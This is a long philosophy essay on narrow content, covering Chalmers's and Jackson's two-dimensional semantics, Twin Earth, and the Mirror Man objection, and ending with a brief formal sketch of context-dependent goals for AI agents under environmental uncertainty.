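The two intensions can disagree about the same world because we can consider that world in two ways. If chemists announced tomorrow that the liquid in our lakes is XYZ and always has been, we would conclude that water is XYZ. Here we consider the XYZ world *as actual*, as a hypothesis about the world we live in.

We can also consider the same world *as counterfactual*, by keeping our chemistry as it is and asking what would have been the case if the lakes had been full of XYZ. According to Kripke and Putnam, water would still have been H2O, and the lakes would have contained something else. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, thinks it isn't obvious that they are right, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

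Gareth Evans's invented name "Julius" illustrates the difference. It refers to whoever invented the zip. If it turns out that Ned Kelly invented the zip, then Kelly is Julius. But if Kelly *had* invented it, he would have been the inventor without being Julius, because "Julius" would still refer to the actual inventor. We can therefore know without any research that Julius invented the zip, if anyone did, even though someone else could have invented it. The primary intension of that thought is true everywhere, but its secondary intension isn't. "Water is H2O" has the reverse pattern, because it took research to discover but, on Kripke's view, could not have been false.

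### Chalmers's test

In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker remarks that philosophers apply this apparatus to examples in the same way but interpret it differently. His diagonal depends on what a sentence would mean in each world. If people in some world use "water is solid" to say that snow is white, the diagonal is true in that world if snow is white there. So the diagonal is a poor guide to what *we* can know by thinking about water.

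A diagonal of this kind also has a value only in contexts where the sentence or thought exists. "Someone is thinking" could then never be false, since any context that contains the thought contains a thinker. Yet it would surely be false in a universe without minds. To construct the diagonal, we would also have to know the wide contents already and decide what must stay constant across contexts for a thought to count as the same one.

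Chalmers avoids these problems by leaving the thought where it is and asking what its thinker should conclude from a hypothesis about the world. The test has four steps:

1. Take a *scenario*, which is a way the world might be, in every detail, for all anyone could tell *a priori* (by reasoning alone, without evidence from experience). For most purposes a centred world can serve as one.
2. Write a *canonical description* D of the scenario. It covers everything physical and mental, and uses words like "I" and "now" to say where in the scenario the thinker is.
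3. Take a sentence S that expresses the thought.
4. Ask whether "if D, then S" is a priori. If it is, the primary intension is true at the scenario. If "if D, then not S" is a priori, the primary intension is false there.

If neither conditional is a priori, as may happen with the thought that someone is tall, the primary intension has no definite value.

For context 1, D would include, in suitably careful words, the claims that the clear stuff I have drunk all my life is XYZ and that there is XYZ in front of me. From D, Oscar can conclude that the beaker contains water. He doesn't need to ask what a copy of his thought would be about in that context, so the scenario need not contain one. For example, "I am a philosopher" is true at a scenario centred on Immanuel Kant, whatever Kant is thinking about, and "I am in a coma" is true at a scenario whose marked individual is in a coma and thinking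 nothing.

Speaks (2007) explains in *More than you ever wanted to know about epistemic two-dimensionalism* why D can't contain the word "water". Suppose D included a sentence about what water is. If we wrote it with the scenario taken as actual, we would already be relying on the primary intension of "water", which the test is meant to determine. If we wrote it with the scenario taken as counterfactual, "water is H2O" would be true even of the XYZ world, and the test would give the wrong answer. Chalmers therefore limits the objective part of D to *semantically neutral* terms, which are roughly those for which nobody can construct a Twin Earth case. This excludes most names, natural-kind words, and words that a speaker uses in deference to experts.

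No human being could take in a complete D, so Chalmers requires only that some possible course of reasoning lead from D to S. He suggests picturing a thinker with a supercomputer that stores the details. In practice a short description is usually enough. It is less clear how to apply the test to animals, which presumably have thoughts but can't assess hypotheses about the whole universe.

There may also be more scenarios than possible worlds. If a god exists necessarily but nobody could show this by reasoning alone, then there is a scenario without a god but no possible world without one. To allow for such cases, Chalmers offers a version of his account in which scenarios are complete hypotheses that reasoning alone can't rule out. Speaks points out that this version makes it true by definition that a thought is a priori exactly when its primary intension is true in every scenario. Chalmers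 admits this, and thinks the apparatus is valuable for what else it can explain.

### Why duplicates agree

Oscar and his twin each think "There is water in my pool." Chalmers compares what they should say about various scenarios. If the lakes and the pool both contain H2O, or both contain XYZ, Oscar and his twin should accept the thought. If the lakes contain XYZ but the pool contains H2O, they should reject it. Even a brain in a vat that was a duplicate of Oscar's could consider these hypotheses and reach the same verdicts.

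The test also covers Burge's arthritis patient, whose concept picks out whatever the people around him call "arthritis". If he accepts that they use the word for ailments outside the joints, he should accept that arthritis can occur in the thigh. If he accepts that they don't, he should reject that claim. His counterpart in the other community should reason the same way. The thought has no truth value in a scenario where nobody uses the word, because it presupposes that someone does.

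A general argument underlies these examples. Duplicates who consider D are considering the same hypothesis, because D contains only neutral terms and words like "I" and "now". If "if D, then S" is a priori for one of them, the corresponding conditional is a priori for the other, because what people can justify by reasoning alone depends on their internal state. So duplicates agree about every scenario, and primary intensions are narrow.

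Chalmers proposes this cautiously, and his argument depends mostly on the claim about justification. An externalist who thinks the twins reason with different concepts could deny that they must be entitled to the same inferences. But it would be odd if a difference in the chemistry of distant lakes could make good a priori reasoning bad.

### True for one twin and false for the other

In Fodor's Lake Superior example, the twins share a narrow content but only one of them is right. Chalmers's account predicts this, because the shared content is false at Fodor's centred world and true at his twin's.

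Fodor could object that having a primary intension is just being evaluable relative to a context, which he already grants to narrow content. But his function returns a wide content, which we then have to evaluate, whereas a primary intension returns a truth value directly. Also, two people can think "I am hungry" when only one of them is right, but that is a weak reason to deny that the thought represents something.

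Jackson, in *Narrow Content and Representation*, makes a similar point with a thought that isn't about the thinker's position. Tom and Dick live in different possible worlds, and each believes that some things are square. Whether each is right depends on his own world, but they believe the same thing. If a content can be true in one world and false in another, it seems a small step to say that it can be true at one position and false at another.

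Block was satisfied with calling narrow content a determinant of content. Primary intensions are more like contents themselves, since one can entail another and two can be compatible or incompatible. Pierre's beliefs that Londres is pretty and that London isn't have compatible primary intensions. Both are true in a scenario where "Londres" names a beautiful, faraway city, perhaps in India, and he lives in a different, ugly city called "London". In his 1991 criticism of White, Block also objected that two people could share a narrow content only if they were functional duplicates, and that any new belief would alter all of a person's narrow contents. Chalmers replies that a new belief usually changes which scenarios a person takes to be actual, without changing what the person should conclude if a given scenario is actual.

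Primary intensions also come closer than Fodor's list to describing how the world seems to someone. The secondary intension of the belief that thermometers contain mercury is true only in worlds where they contain an element with a certain atomic number. Chalmers says he wouldn't be at all surprised to learn that mercury had a different atomic number, so this restriction isn't part of the picture of the world that guides his actions.

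Primary intensions are also too coarse to distinguish one mathematical truth from another. "Two plus two is four" and "pi is irrational" are both true in every scenario, so they have the same primary intension, as do theorems that are very hard to prove. Chalmers thinks a finer-grained notion could separate them, but leaves the details for other work.

### Desires need the whole table

The diagonal doesn't fully capture the content of desires. In a footnote, Chalmers says a desire's content is in general two-dimensional, because which worlds it favours can depend on which scenario is actual. His example is "I wish I were two inches taller."

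If someone with this wish is 68 inches tall, the wish favours worlds where that person is 70 inches tall. If the same person had been 60 inches tall, it would have favoured worlds where he or she was 62. Each row of the table therefore describes a wish that could be satisfied. But the diagonal is false everywhere, because it requires the person to be two inches taller than he or she is, which is impossible.

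Oscar's desire for water has the same structure, except that it concerns a liquid instead of a height. So for desires, we can't replace the mapping theory's function with a single truth condition. We still need something that returns a set of favoured worlds for each context.

### Jackson on words and beliefs

In *Why We Need A-Intensions*, Jackson (2004) arrives at primary intensions by thinking about communication. For centuries people told one another where to find water without knowing that it was H2O. They can't have been telling one another that there was H2O in a certain place, because then it would not have been a discovery that water is H2O.

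He takes a clue from the word "actually". "Actually, there are electrons" tells us no more than "There are electrons." But if "actually" always refers back to our own world, the first sentence is true of every possible world, including those without electrons. To recover what the two sentences have in common, we suppose of each world in turn that it is the actual one. The word "actual" then makes no difference:

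"The actual F is G" is true at *w*, supposing that *w* is actual, if and only if "The F is G" is true at *w*.

If "water" means roughly "the actual watery stuff", the A-intension of "There is water" is the set of worlds that contain watery stuff, whatever its chemistry. The equivalence also answers a worry that Block had raised with Jackson, by showing that truth at a world taken as actual needs no special kind of truth.

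For this to work, some property must fix what "water" refers to, and speakers must know which property it is. Jackson compares words with the flags that ships once flew to report disease. A harbourmaster could learn of yellow fever from a yellow flag only because people knew what the flag stood for. The property may involve experts, so Putnam did know one difference between beeches and elms, since he knew that experts call only the former "beeches". Speakers can also know the property without being able to put it into words. Logic students can tell well-formed formulas from ill-formed ones, and can fix the ill-formed ones, before anyone gives them the definition. Jackson thinks people know the property for "water" in the same implicit way, and reveal it in their verdicts on cases like Twin Earth.

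Unlike Chalmers, Jackson draws the distinction between the two intensions only for language. Suppose he hears a stranger talking on the telephone on the other side of a wall, and decides to call him "Harry". The name refers to that man in every possible world. But choosing a name doesn't change Jackson's view of what is going on next door. The sentence he would now use has two different intensions, but the belief it expresses has a single content, which the sentence's A-intension captures.

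This affects how we should understand Twin Earth. Jackson considers what "water" might mean if both planets exist in our universe:

- If it means any watery stuff, or any kind of stuff that is mostly watery, both twins' words apply to both liquids.
- If it means *the* one kind that is mostly watery, there are two such kinds, and neither twin's word refers to anything.
- If it means the mostly watery kind that stands in a certain relation to the speaker, the twins' words refer to different liquids.

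Only the last gives Putnam's verdict. But it also makes beliefs about water resemble the belief that there is an apple above one's own head, which duplicates can share even when only one of them has an apple there. Jackson holds that the twins refer to different things because they are at different centres, and that this isn't a difference in how they take things to be.

Jackson argues that causal history alone doesn't determine what the twins refer to. A defender of causal theories could say that they refer to different liquids simply because they have dealt with different liquids, but Jackson answers that people on Earth have dealt with watery stuff just as much as with H2O. He also imagines scientists on each planet who infer from a gap in their periodic table that there is an undiscovered element, and call it "elusium". The two elements are different, and neither group has interacted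 with the one it names. This shows that contact with a thing isn't necessary for referring to it, although the scientists do have contact with the other elements in their tables, and a causal theorist could appeal to that contact.

Stalnaker's answer to the Pierre case was that the way the world is according to a thinker may depend on the thinker's surroundings as much as language does. Jackson compares belief to lactose intolerance, which involves a causal relation to lactose but is shared by duplicates. Beliefs could also involve causal relations to the environment and still be narrow. This removes one reason for thinking that beliefs are wide, but it doesn't show that they are narrow. Jackson says that knowledge isn't narrow, and Stalnaker could hold that belief is more like knowledge than like lactose intolerance.

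Jackson also claims less than Chalmers, who says that every possible duplicate shares a primary intension. Jackson defends narrow content only for duplicates within our own world, and he thinks it implausible that belief content stays the same across all possible worlds.

In 1979 David Lewis had proposed a related view without a second dimension. According to Lewis, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Oscar and his twin might each self-ascribe the property of living near lakes full of drinkable liquid, and the possible individuals with that property correspond to a set of centred worlds. By 1994 Lewis was arguing that this content is narrow and has the main explanatory role. Chalmers describes him as also holding that wide content is an artefact of how we report beliefs. Chalmers regards Lewis's account as highly compatible with his own, although Lewis gives no general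 rule for which centred worlds belong to a belief.

### Is there a neutral vocabulary?

Chalmers needs a language for writing D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer among those who have questioned whether any language could meet his conditions. "Liquid" isn't neutral, because there could be a place where very fine sand looks and flows like our liquids. "Electron" is a natural-kind word, so even descriptions in physics would need rewriting. If Burge is right that the meanings of most of our words depend on how other people use them, little ordinary vocabulary is left for writing D.

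Chalmers has a good reply to one version of this complaint. He offers phrases like "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes" only as rough guides to the primary intension of "water". The intension is the function itself, and summarising it in wide words doesn't make it wide. The same reply works against critics like Soames, who take him to hold that "water" is equivalent to a description such as "the actual watery stuff". Speaks agrees that Chalmers's later view doesn't commit him to this, but notes that he did say it about "water" in an earlier book. Speaks also sees some irony here, since Jackson and others had used people's ability to say what a word would pick out to argue *for* description theories.

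The test depends on D, however, so D is more than a rough guide. Chalmers appeals to an idealised language that contains a complete description of every scenario. He argues that words like "water" don't help us distinguish any more epistemic possibilities, so there must also be a complete description without them. The existence of some complete description is close to a stipulation about the ideal language, but the claim about words like "water" is more substantial. It would be false if we could single out some feature of a scenario only with a word that isn't neutral. Jackson is less exposed to this problem, because he defines A-intensions directly in terms of worlds and allows that we may have no words for the properties that fix reference. But even he has to describe a case to people before he can find out what they would call "water" in it.

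For many purposes, a weaker kind of narrowness could be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as relative to a set of possibilities. If we consider only environments where "liquid" applies to the same things, we can safely use the word to describe those environments, and duplicates in any of them will share the resulting content.

### Do speakers know what their words would pick out?

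Even if we could write D, "if D, then the beaker contains water" might not be a priori. Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the two-dimensional framework can't explain or ground a priori truth. Chalmers agrees, since we can't work out how to fill in a table from its rows and columns alone. He takes the notion of the a priori for granted and uses it to define the primary intension.

Chalmers and Jackson defended this use of it in 2001. They start from the point that we can ordinarily tell whether water is H2O if we know enough about how the stuff around us looks and behaves, where it is and what it is made of. We could still have told if the facts had been different. So we should be able to say what follows if a given scenario is actual, and we need no further facts from experience because D already contains the relevant ones. They also argued there for a bolder claim, which the test doesn't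 depend on, that the truths of physics and of conscious experience, together with the thinker's position and a statement that this is all there is, imply every other truth.

But chemists who identified water with H2O relied on standards of good explanation, such as a preference for simple theories, as well as on facts. If people learnt those standards from experience, a verdict on D may rest on experience even if D leaves out no facts. Chalmers could reply that D includes whatever evidence would support those standards. That seems right for evidence about chemistry, but weighing any evidence already requires some standards, and it is unclear that a list of facts could provide them. If those basic standards are a priori, his account survives, but it then depends on a view about reasoning in general as well as a view about words.

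Kripke's own method offers Chalmers and Jackson some support. To show that "Gödel" doesn't mean "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", Kripke asked his readers to suppose that Gödel had stolen the proof from a man called Schmidt. Readers judge, without investigating either man, that the name would still refer to the thief. Philosophers who accept a causal theory because of such cases already rely on the ability Chalmers describes. Jackson adds the example of an expedition to find Atlantis. It would be bizarre if its leader said she needn't be able to tell anyone how she would know when she had found it.

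People's verdicts are not always so firm. Putnam's readers are expected to say that H2O on a distant planet is water even if it is black and tarry. Jackson, following Lewis, thinks that ordinary speakers had never decided this, and that Putnam's article moved philosophers towards one answer. If so, someone who thinks hard about such a case may be deciding how to use the word, and until they decide, the primary intension has no definite value for that case.

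Chalmers offers an alternative for those who, like Quine, reject the a priori altogether. They can drop the requirement that "if D, then S" be a priori, and ask only whether someone who provisionally accepted D would then rationally accept S. This gives a function very similar to the primary intension, although the two may differ in some cases. Duplicates would presumably still share this function, because whatever they had learnt from experience would have left the same traces in each. But the function might change as they learnt more.

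## Do internal facts single out one function?

The mapping theory pairs each context with what Oscar's thought would be about if he had it there. To find the pairs, we need a way to tell when a thought in another context is the same thought. Block pressed this point against the theory in *What Narrow Content Is Not* (1991), and in 1999 he and Stalnaker argued that the likely ways of telling all give the wrong result. A more recent argument, about a man with a symmetrical brain, suggests that a thought may have no single function even if everything inside its thinker stays the same.

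### What has to stay the same

Suppose that when Oscar believes that water is wet, his brain contains a pattern that works like the sentence "Water is wet". Like a written sentence, the pattern could have meant something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Block and Stalnaker, considers what we might hold constant when we look for this belief in other contexts.

We could hold only the brain pattern constant across contexts, whatever it means in each. But in some contexts the same pattern means that dogs have fur. If one of those contexts has furry dogs and nothing like water, Oscar's belief that water is wet would be true there. From a function like this we learn what a brain pattern might have meant, but very little about how Oscar thinks of water.

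If we hold the wide content constant, we consider only contexts where the pattern means that water is wet. This excludes contexts where the pattern means something about dogs, but it also excludes Twin Earth, where the pattern means that XYZ is wet. The function then returns the same wide content for every context it covers, so it can't explain how the twins share something while thinking about different liquids.

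If we hold the narrow content constant, we keep Twin Earth and leave out the dogs, as we want. But we would then need to know the narrow content to construct the function that was supposed to specify it.

Fodor's talk of neurologically identical people suggests another answer, which is to hold everything inside Oscar constant, from his memories of drinking to his readiness to fetch a jug. We can describe all of that without mentioning content, so the account isn't circular. It is also hard to see how someone with all of Oscar's habits could be thinking about dogs where Oscar thinks about water. But only duplicates could then share a narrow content, which was Block's complaint about White's theory. If the thinker at the centre is part of the context, two people who differ in any way, even in their opinions about tea, have functions with no inputs in common.

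A less demanding version would hold constant only the part of Oscar's internal state that fixes reference, which is close to what Block had proposed in 1986. Oscar could then change his mind about tea and keep his function. But this version needs a way to identify that part. If we choose it by checking which choice keeps Twin Earth and leaves out the dogs, we are using the function to identify the part that is supposed to fix the function. Psychologists might identify it independently, say by finding out which of people's dispositions survive when they change their minds about water. But that would be a discovery about how minds work, and the mapping theory can't assume it.

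### Leaving the thought where it is

Chalmers's test seems to avoid the whole problem. It depends on what Oscar, as he actually is, should conclude from a description of a scenario, so it doesn't require finding a counterpart of his thought among the furry dogs.

We still need a way to pick out the thought we are testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with weighing an animal. We can weigh a dog without deciding whether to classify it as a Pomeranian or a canine. But if someone asks for the weight of "that thing over there", we need to know whether they mean the dog, its front leg, or the dog and the neighbouring cat together. Oscar's belief that water is wet may be more like the second case, because it is unclear whether it is separate from his beliefs that water is a liquid and that it forms droplets, or whether it has any particular location in his brain.

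Chalmers identifies the thought by a sentence that expresses it, but people can use the same sentence to express thoughts with different narrow contents. An expert chemist also says "Water is wet", but his concept, unlike Oscar's, is explicitly a concept of H2O. The chemist's duplicate on Twin Earth therefore believes that H2O is wet, and mistakenly thinks that it fills the lakes. So the test has to use the sentence as Oscar understands it. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, accept that speakers can differ in this way, but hold that each speaker's verdicts can still be a priori.

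Block and Stalnaker think those verdicts also depend on theories speakers have absorbed from their scientific culture. If so, we would face the original problem again, because we would have to decide which of Oscar's beliefs to hold constant while he considers the scenario.

Chalmers and Jackson answer that such a theory can't justify a verdict. If the scenario contradicts the theory, Oscar can't rely on it, and if the scenario supports it, he can work that out from the description. Besides, Oscar's twin has learned the same theories, so the two would still reach the same verdict.

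Chalmers and Jackson concede in their reply that our concepts are almost certainly indeterminate to a high degree, which is a stronger objection to the idea of a single function. They discuss the word "rheumatism", which people came to use for a familiar syndrome as scientists learnt more about the various diseases behind it. Chalmers and Jackson allow that it may have been equally rational to use the word for the most common of those diseases. Two duplicates who lived before the discovery, in communities with different habits, could have come to use the word differently without either of them misusing it. If so, what they had in their heads fixed a family of functions that match in most scenarios and differ in a few.

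### A test for narrow content

Still, a family of very similar functions might be enough for most purposes. The philosophers Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raise a more radical objection in their book *Narrow Content* (2018) and summarise it in *Précis of narrow content* (2020).

They use *thought* to mean a particular mental state that belongs to one agent at one time. A *content assignment* gives a content to every possible thought, and each content determines a function from *indices* to truth values. An index lists whatever the truth of a content may depend on. If it lists only a possible world, contents are ordinary truth conditions. If it lists a world, an agent and a time, it is a centred world, and contents can be like Chalmers's primary intensions.

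Every thought also has a *qualitative profile*, which covers what the thought is like in itself and how it relates to the rest of the agent's inner life, over the agent's whole history. The profile includes only general features, such as a pattern of firing, not the identity of particular things, such as this very neuron. The corresponding thoughts of exact duplicates therefore have the same profile. A content assignment is *narrow* if it always gives the same content to thoughts with the same profile.

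Narrow assignments are easy to construct. For example, one gives every thought the content that two plus two is four. Anyone who thinks narrow content is worth having must therefore require more than narrowness, and a modest requirement is that contents determine the correct truth values. Write *A*(*t*) for the content that assignment *A* gives to thought *t*, and *i*(*t*) for the index at which *t* occurs. The assignment is *truth-conditional* if, for every thought *t*, *A*(*t*) applied to *i*(*t*) returns the actual truth value of *t*.

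Now take two thoughts, *s* and *t*, with the same profile and the same index. If *A* is narrow, *A*(*s*) and *A*(*t*) are the same content, and so

*A*(*s*)(*i*(*s*)) = *A*(*t*)(*i*(*t*)).

If *A* is also truth-conditional, *s* and *t* must have the same truth value. So a single pair of thoughts with the same profile, the same index and different truth values would show that no assignment is both narrow and truth-conditional. Keeping both properties would require adding something to the index so that the two thoughts have different indices.

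### Mirror Man

Such a pair is easy to find if an index is just a possible world. Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250." Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is in room 251. Adding the agent to the index solves this.

Another example is Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats exactly, forever, as she travels back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth. On each planet she has a thought about what she calls "water". The two thoughts have the same profile, world and agent, but one can be true and the other false. Adding a time to the index solves this problem too.

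Chalmers can handle the cases so far, since his centred worlds include an individual and a time. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne also describe Mirror Man, whose left half is an exact mirror image of his right half, including the brain. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on one side of him, and a perfect wax copy of Fine stands on the other. Mirror Man has two thoughts that he would express as "Kit is human", one in each hemisphere. The thought about Fine is true, and the thought about the wax copy is false. Yet the two thoughts have the same profile and occur in the same world, in the same agent, at the same time.

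The case is just as awkward for Fodor. Nothing inside Mirror Man distinguishes his two thoughts except that there are two of them, yet one is about a man and the other about a lump of wax. He has both thoughts in the same context, and a function assigns only one wide content to each context, so no single function could belong to both.

One could add more to the index, such as a location. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne respond with further cases of the same kind, which is why they call their argument the *parameter proliferation argument*. They think the additions that would stop the counterexamples, such as the thought itself, lead to an extreme relativism about truth.

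Mirror Man is also a problem for the idea that narrow content explains how thoughts are rationally connected. The thought on his left follows trivially from itself, but it doesn't follow from the thought on his right. If both have the same narrow content, narrow content can't explain the difference.

Nobody is perfectly symmetrical, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that the same lesson applies to any thinker whose asymmetries make no difference to his psychology. A similar problem had already come up in a less exotic case, David Austin's "Two Tubes", in which a person looks through a separate tube with each eye, sees two matching spots, and wonders whether this one is that one. Chalmers and Jackson conceded in a 2001 footnote that such cases require a centred world to specify more than the thinker and the time, and suggested adding what certain special demonstratives refer to.

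### Objections to the case

Hattiangadi (2019), in *In Defence of Narrow Content*, suggests that Mirror Man's hemispheres are in effect two agents, in which case the agent in the index is enough to separate his thoughts. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, similarly worries that the story treats Mirror Man as one agent by stipulation, when it would be natural to ask whether his halves work together and what he believes as a whole. If they don't work together, he is more like a pair of conjoined twins.

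Another response is to deny that mirror images are duplicates. A left glove doesn't fit a right hand, and Chalmers suggested in a 2018 review of the book that Mirror Man's two thoughts differ in a similar way. Jerzak imagines an orange and a lemon that are alike except that certain molecules in one are mirror images of those in the other. If handedness isn't an internal feature, then being a lemon depends on something outside the fruit, but only on a convention about which orientation counts as "left", which a standard glove kept in a Paris vault could settle. Jerzak proposes that a content is "quite narrow" if the thought's profile and one fact of that sort together fix it, which is still very different from depending on the chemistry of the lakes.

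This seems right about Mirror Man, but the example is easy to change so that the halves don't differ in handedness. A thinker's two halves could match by rotation rather than reflection, like the two halves of the king on a playing card, and both would then have the same handedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have cases of their own to which neither the reply about handedness nor the reply about two agents applies.

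Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that the book fails to distinguish indexical thoughts from other thoughts, and that a large class of its arguments is therefore irrelevant. Sawyer is unsympathetic to narrow content, so the objection isn't an attempt to protect it. But defenders of the mapping theory can hardly use this reply, because their theory models "water" entirely on indexicals such as "I".

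*Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) recommends denying that the paired thoughts differ in truth value. This is hard to accept for their wide contents, since only one of the things Mirror Man is thinking about is human. But a thought's narrow content might differ in truth value from its wide content. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, make this point against the demand for truth-conditionality, which assumes that each thought has just one truth value to get right. Accepting this point would weaken the link between narrow and wide content that the mapping theory was meant to explain.

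### Content for whole thinkers

Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, questions whether people have separate thoughts inside them. The traditional question was whether *believing that snow is white* is an intrinsic state of a person. We can say that someone believed this last week, but it is odd to say that he believed it by the window, which suggests that beliefs don't have locations. Jerzak points out that Stalnaker also doubted whether we can identify a belief apart from its content and then ask what that same belief would have meant on Twin Earth.

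Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne had already argued that a test applied to whole agents misses some cases of dependence on the environment. They imagine duplicate brains, each with one belief in a red hemisphere and one in a blue hemisphere. In the first brain, the red belief is that *p* and the blue belief is that *q*. The second brain is near a baboon, whose presence in this story swaps the contents, so the red belief is that *q* and the blue belief is that *p*. Both agents believe *p* and *q*, so they match on the test, even though the content of each separate belief depends on whether a baboon is nearby.

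Byrne replies that we can expose the difference by removing the blue hemisphere from both agents. One then believes *p* and the other *q*, although they are still duplicates. Jerzak adds that a holist like Stalnaker wouldn't accept the story's separate beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about how this affects Mirror Man. Byrne thinks it strengthens the case against narrow content, because without separate thoughts there is nothing further to add to the index. In a 2021 reply, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their objections to whole-agent content were not decisive, and described a version of it for which Mirror Man is not a problem. Much depends on what we assign to the agent. A list of his beliefs would need two entries for Kit, and nothing internal distinguishes them. We could instead assign him one overall picture of his surroundings, with a human being on each side of him,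 and that picture is simply false.

In 1982 Daniel Dennett proposed a way to find such an overall picture. Roughly, a centred world belongs to a person's narrow content if the person is ideally suited to it, so that their efforts there succeed. The method works for cats and dogs, and it doesn't need wide content as a starting point. But people are better suited to worlds where no murderer is chasing them, even when they believe one is. If we ask instead which worlds a person is best prepared to cope with, martial arts training seems to give people beliefs about attackers they don't expect to meet. A baby who pulls its hand away from something hot is suited to a world in which heat does damage, but it presumably has no beliefs about that.

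An overall picture may be enough to predict behaviour, which Jerzak thinks the book neglects, but it doesn't single out the function that belongs to Oscar's concept of water.

### Letting the particular thought count

Those who want to keep Mirror Man's thoughts separate can include the thought itself in the index. Any two thoughts, including his, then have different indices, so no counterexample of this form can arise. Chalmers thinks the idea has some promise. The truth of "the thinker of this very thought is human" does seem to depend on which thought it is.

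Getting the truth values right is now too easy. We could give every thought the same content, namely the function that takes a thought and a world and returns "true" if that thought is true in that world. This assignment is both narrow and truth-conditional, but it gives us no information about what anyone thinks. *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism* (Speaks 2020) explores ways of developing the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Speaks concludes that a version with the right consequences for a priori knowledge will collapse into *quasi-internalism*.

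Quasi-internalism is the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker, including *which* particular thoughts and experiences are there as well as what they are like. Bourget and Mendelovici defend such a view. Two of Mirror Man's thoughts might each pick out their object as *the person who caused this experience*, but point to different experiences. The thoughts would then differ in content, although nothing outside Mirror Man contributed to the content of either. Chalmers says that such a view would still be "internalist enough to be interesting".

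Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that this test is too permissive to be interesting. One of their reasons is that if mental events couldn't have occurred in any world but their own, no two possible thoughts share their internal particulars, so every assignment passes automatically. Bourget and Mendelovici reply with the example of an object defined to be just like Tom Hanks's nose but to exist only in the actual world. Hanks can have that object on his face only if every galaxy is exactly where it actually is, so having it isn't an internal feature of him and shouldn't count in the test.

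They answer the more general charge by requiring that a thought really represent its narrow content, which rules out contents that philosophers have assigned by some trick. This requirement gives the view substance, but it leaves open how to tell which contents a thought represents.

For the mapping theory there is a more immediate cost. Oscar and his twin have different experiences, in the sense in which two copies of a book are different objects, so quasi-internalism allows their contents to differ. By the duplicate test, such contents aren't narrow. What the twins still share is a rule with a gap in it. It can be written as a function of two things, a context *c* and an experience *e* in that context:

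*g*(*c*, *e*) = whatever caused *e* in *c*, in the right way.

Given Mirror Man's context, *g* returns Kit Fine for the experience on one side and the wax figure for the experience on the other. Given the experiences behind each twin's concept of water, it returns H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his twin. So the mapping theory can survive Mirror Man if its input specifies which internal item we are asking about. But something in the thinker must make *g* the correct rule. Otherwise we could always choose the rule "whatever this thought is about", and we would learn nothing from it.

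### Narrower and wider

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne are less hostile to the idea that *relations* between thoughts are internal. They imagine four identical spheres at the corners of a square, with one rod joining A to B and another joining C to D. Individually, the spheres have the same profile, since each is joined to exactly one other, but it is an internal fact about the system that A is joined to B and not to C. Similarly, something internal might link two uses of "Dave" in a person's head, so that the thought "Dave is Dave" feels secure. They have reservations about this too, but think it more promising than giving each use its own narrow content. It would also fit the case of Pierre, whose "Londres" and "London" lack the link.

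Curtis Brown, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on narrow content, suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree. Someone who sees an apple would be in the same internal state if everything but the apple's facing surface were missing. So "she sees the facing surface of an apple" describes her more narrowly than "she sees an apple". It isn't completely narrow, because the thing in front of her could be wax or a hologram. Similarly, Oscar's belief that the colourless, odourless liquid called "water" is wet is narrower than his belief that water is wet. One content is narrower than another if we have to go further from the actual world to find a duplicate who lacks it. Perhaps no content is narrow at every distance, but it can still be useful to call some contents narrower than others, just as it is useful to call some things flatter than others even though nothing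 is perfectly flat.

Distance from the actual world is hard to measure, and the example of jade shows that twin cases can be quite close to it. Brown's other suggestion is to make narrowness relative to a set of environments, which avoids the need to measure distance. Fewer contents count as narrow when the set is larger.

If the lakes contain H2O in every environment in the set, even the content that water is wet is narrow, but the function is trivial because it returns the same liquid every time. Adding Twin Earth makes the function's value vary with the environment. If we also add symmetrical thinkers, or cases like "rheumatism" that nobody has yet had to decide, the function may no longer have a single value for each context. A useful set has to include enough environments for the targets to vary, but few enough for the thinker's internal state to settle which target goes with which environment.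 A thinker can still end up in an environment outside the set, where there may be several equally good candidates for what a thought is about, or none.

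## What would it mean to give an AI a goal of this form?

Designers who want a machine to fetch water could tell it to fetch H2O, if they are sure that H2O is what they want. Or they could give it the rule that Oscar shares with his twin and leave the machine to work out which liquid the rule picks out.

Giving an AI a goal of this form takes more than the mapping theory provides. Oscar's inner state may fix a function from contexts to liquids, but he doesn't use that function to decide what to do, and he may never notice that he is drinking the wrong liquid. A machine that merely had such a function could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the machine has to treat the function as its goal and act on its best estimate of the function's output.

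### The definition

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the goal "fill the tank with H2O", it might assign 1 to outcomes in which the tank holds H2O and 0 to all others. A *context-dependent goal* is a function *G* that takes an environment *e* and returns a utility function *G*(*e*). The number that this utility function assigns to an outcome *o* is *G*(*e*)(*o*).

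*G* is like Fodor's function, except that it maps environments to utility functions instead of wide contents. Two copies of the same program, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, can share *G* and still pursue different liquids.

An agent that knew its environment could simply maximise *G*(*e*). An agent that is unsure has to weigh the possibilities, so the value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *P*(*e* | evidence) × E[*G*(*e*) | *a*, *e*].

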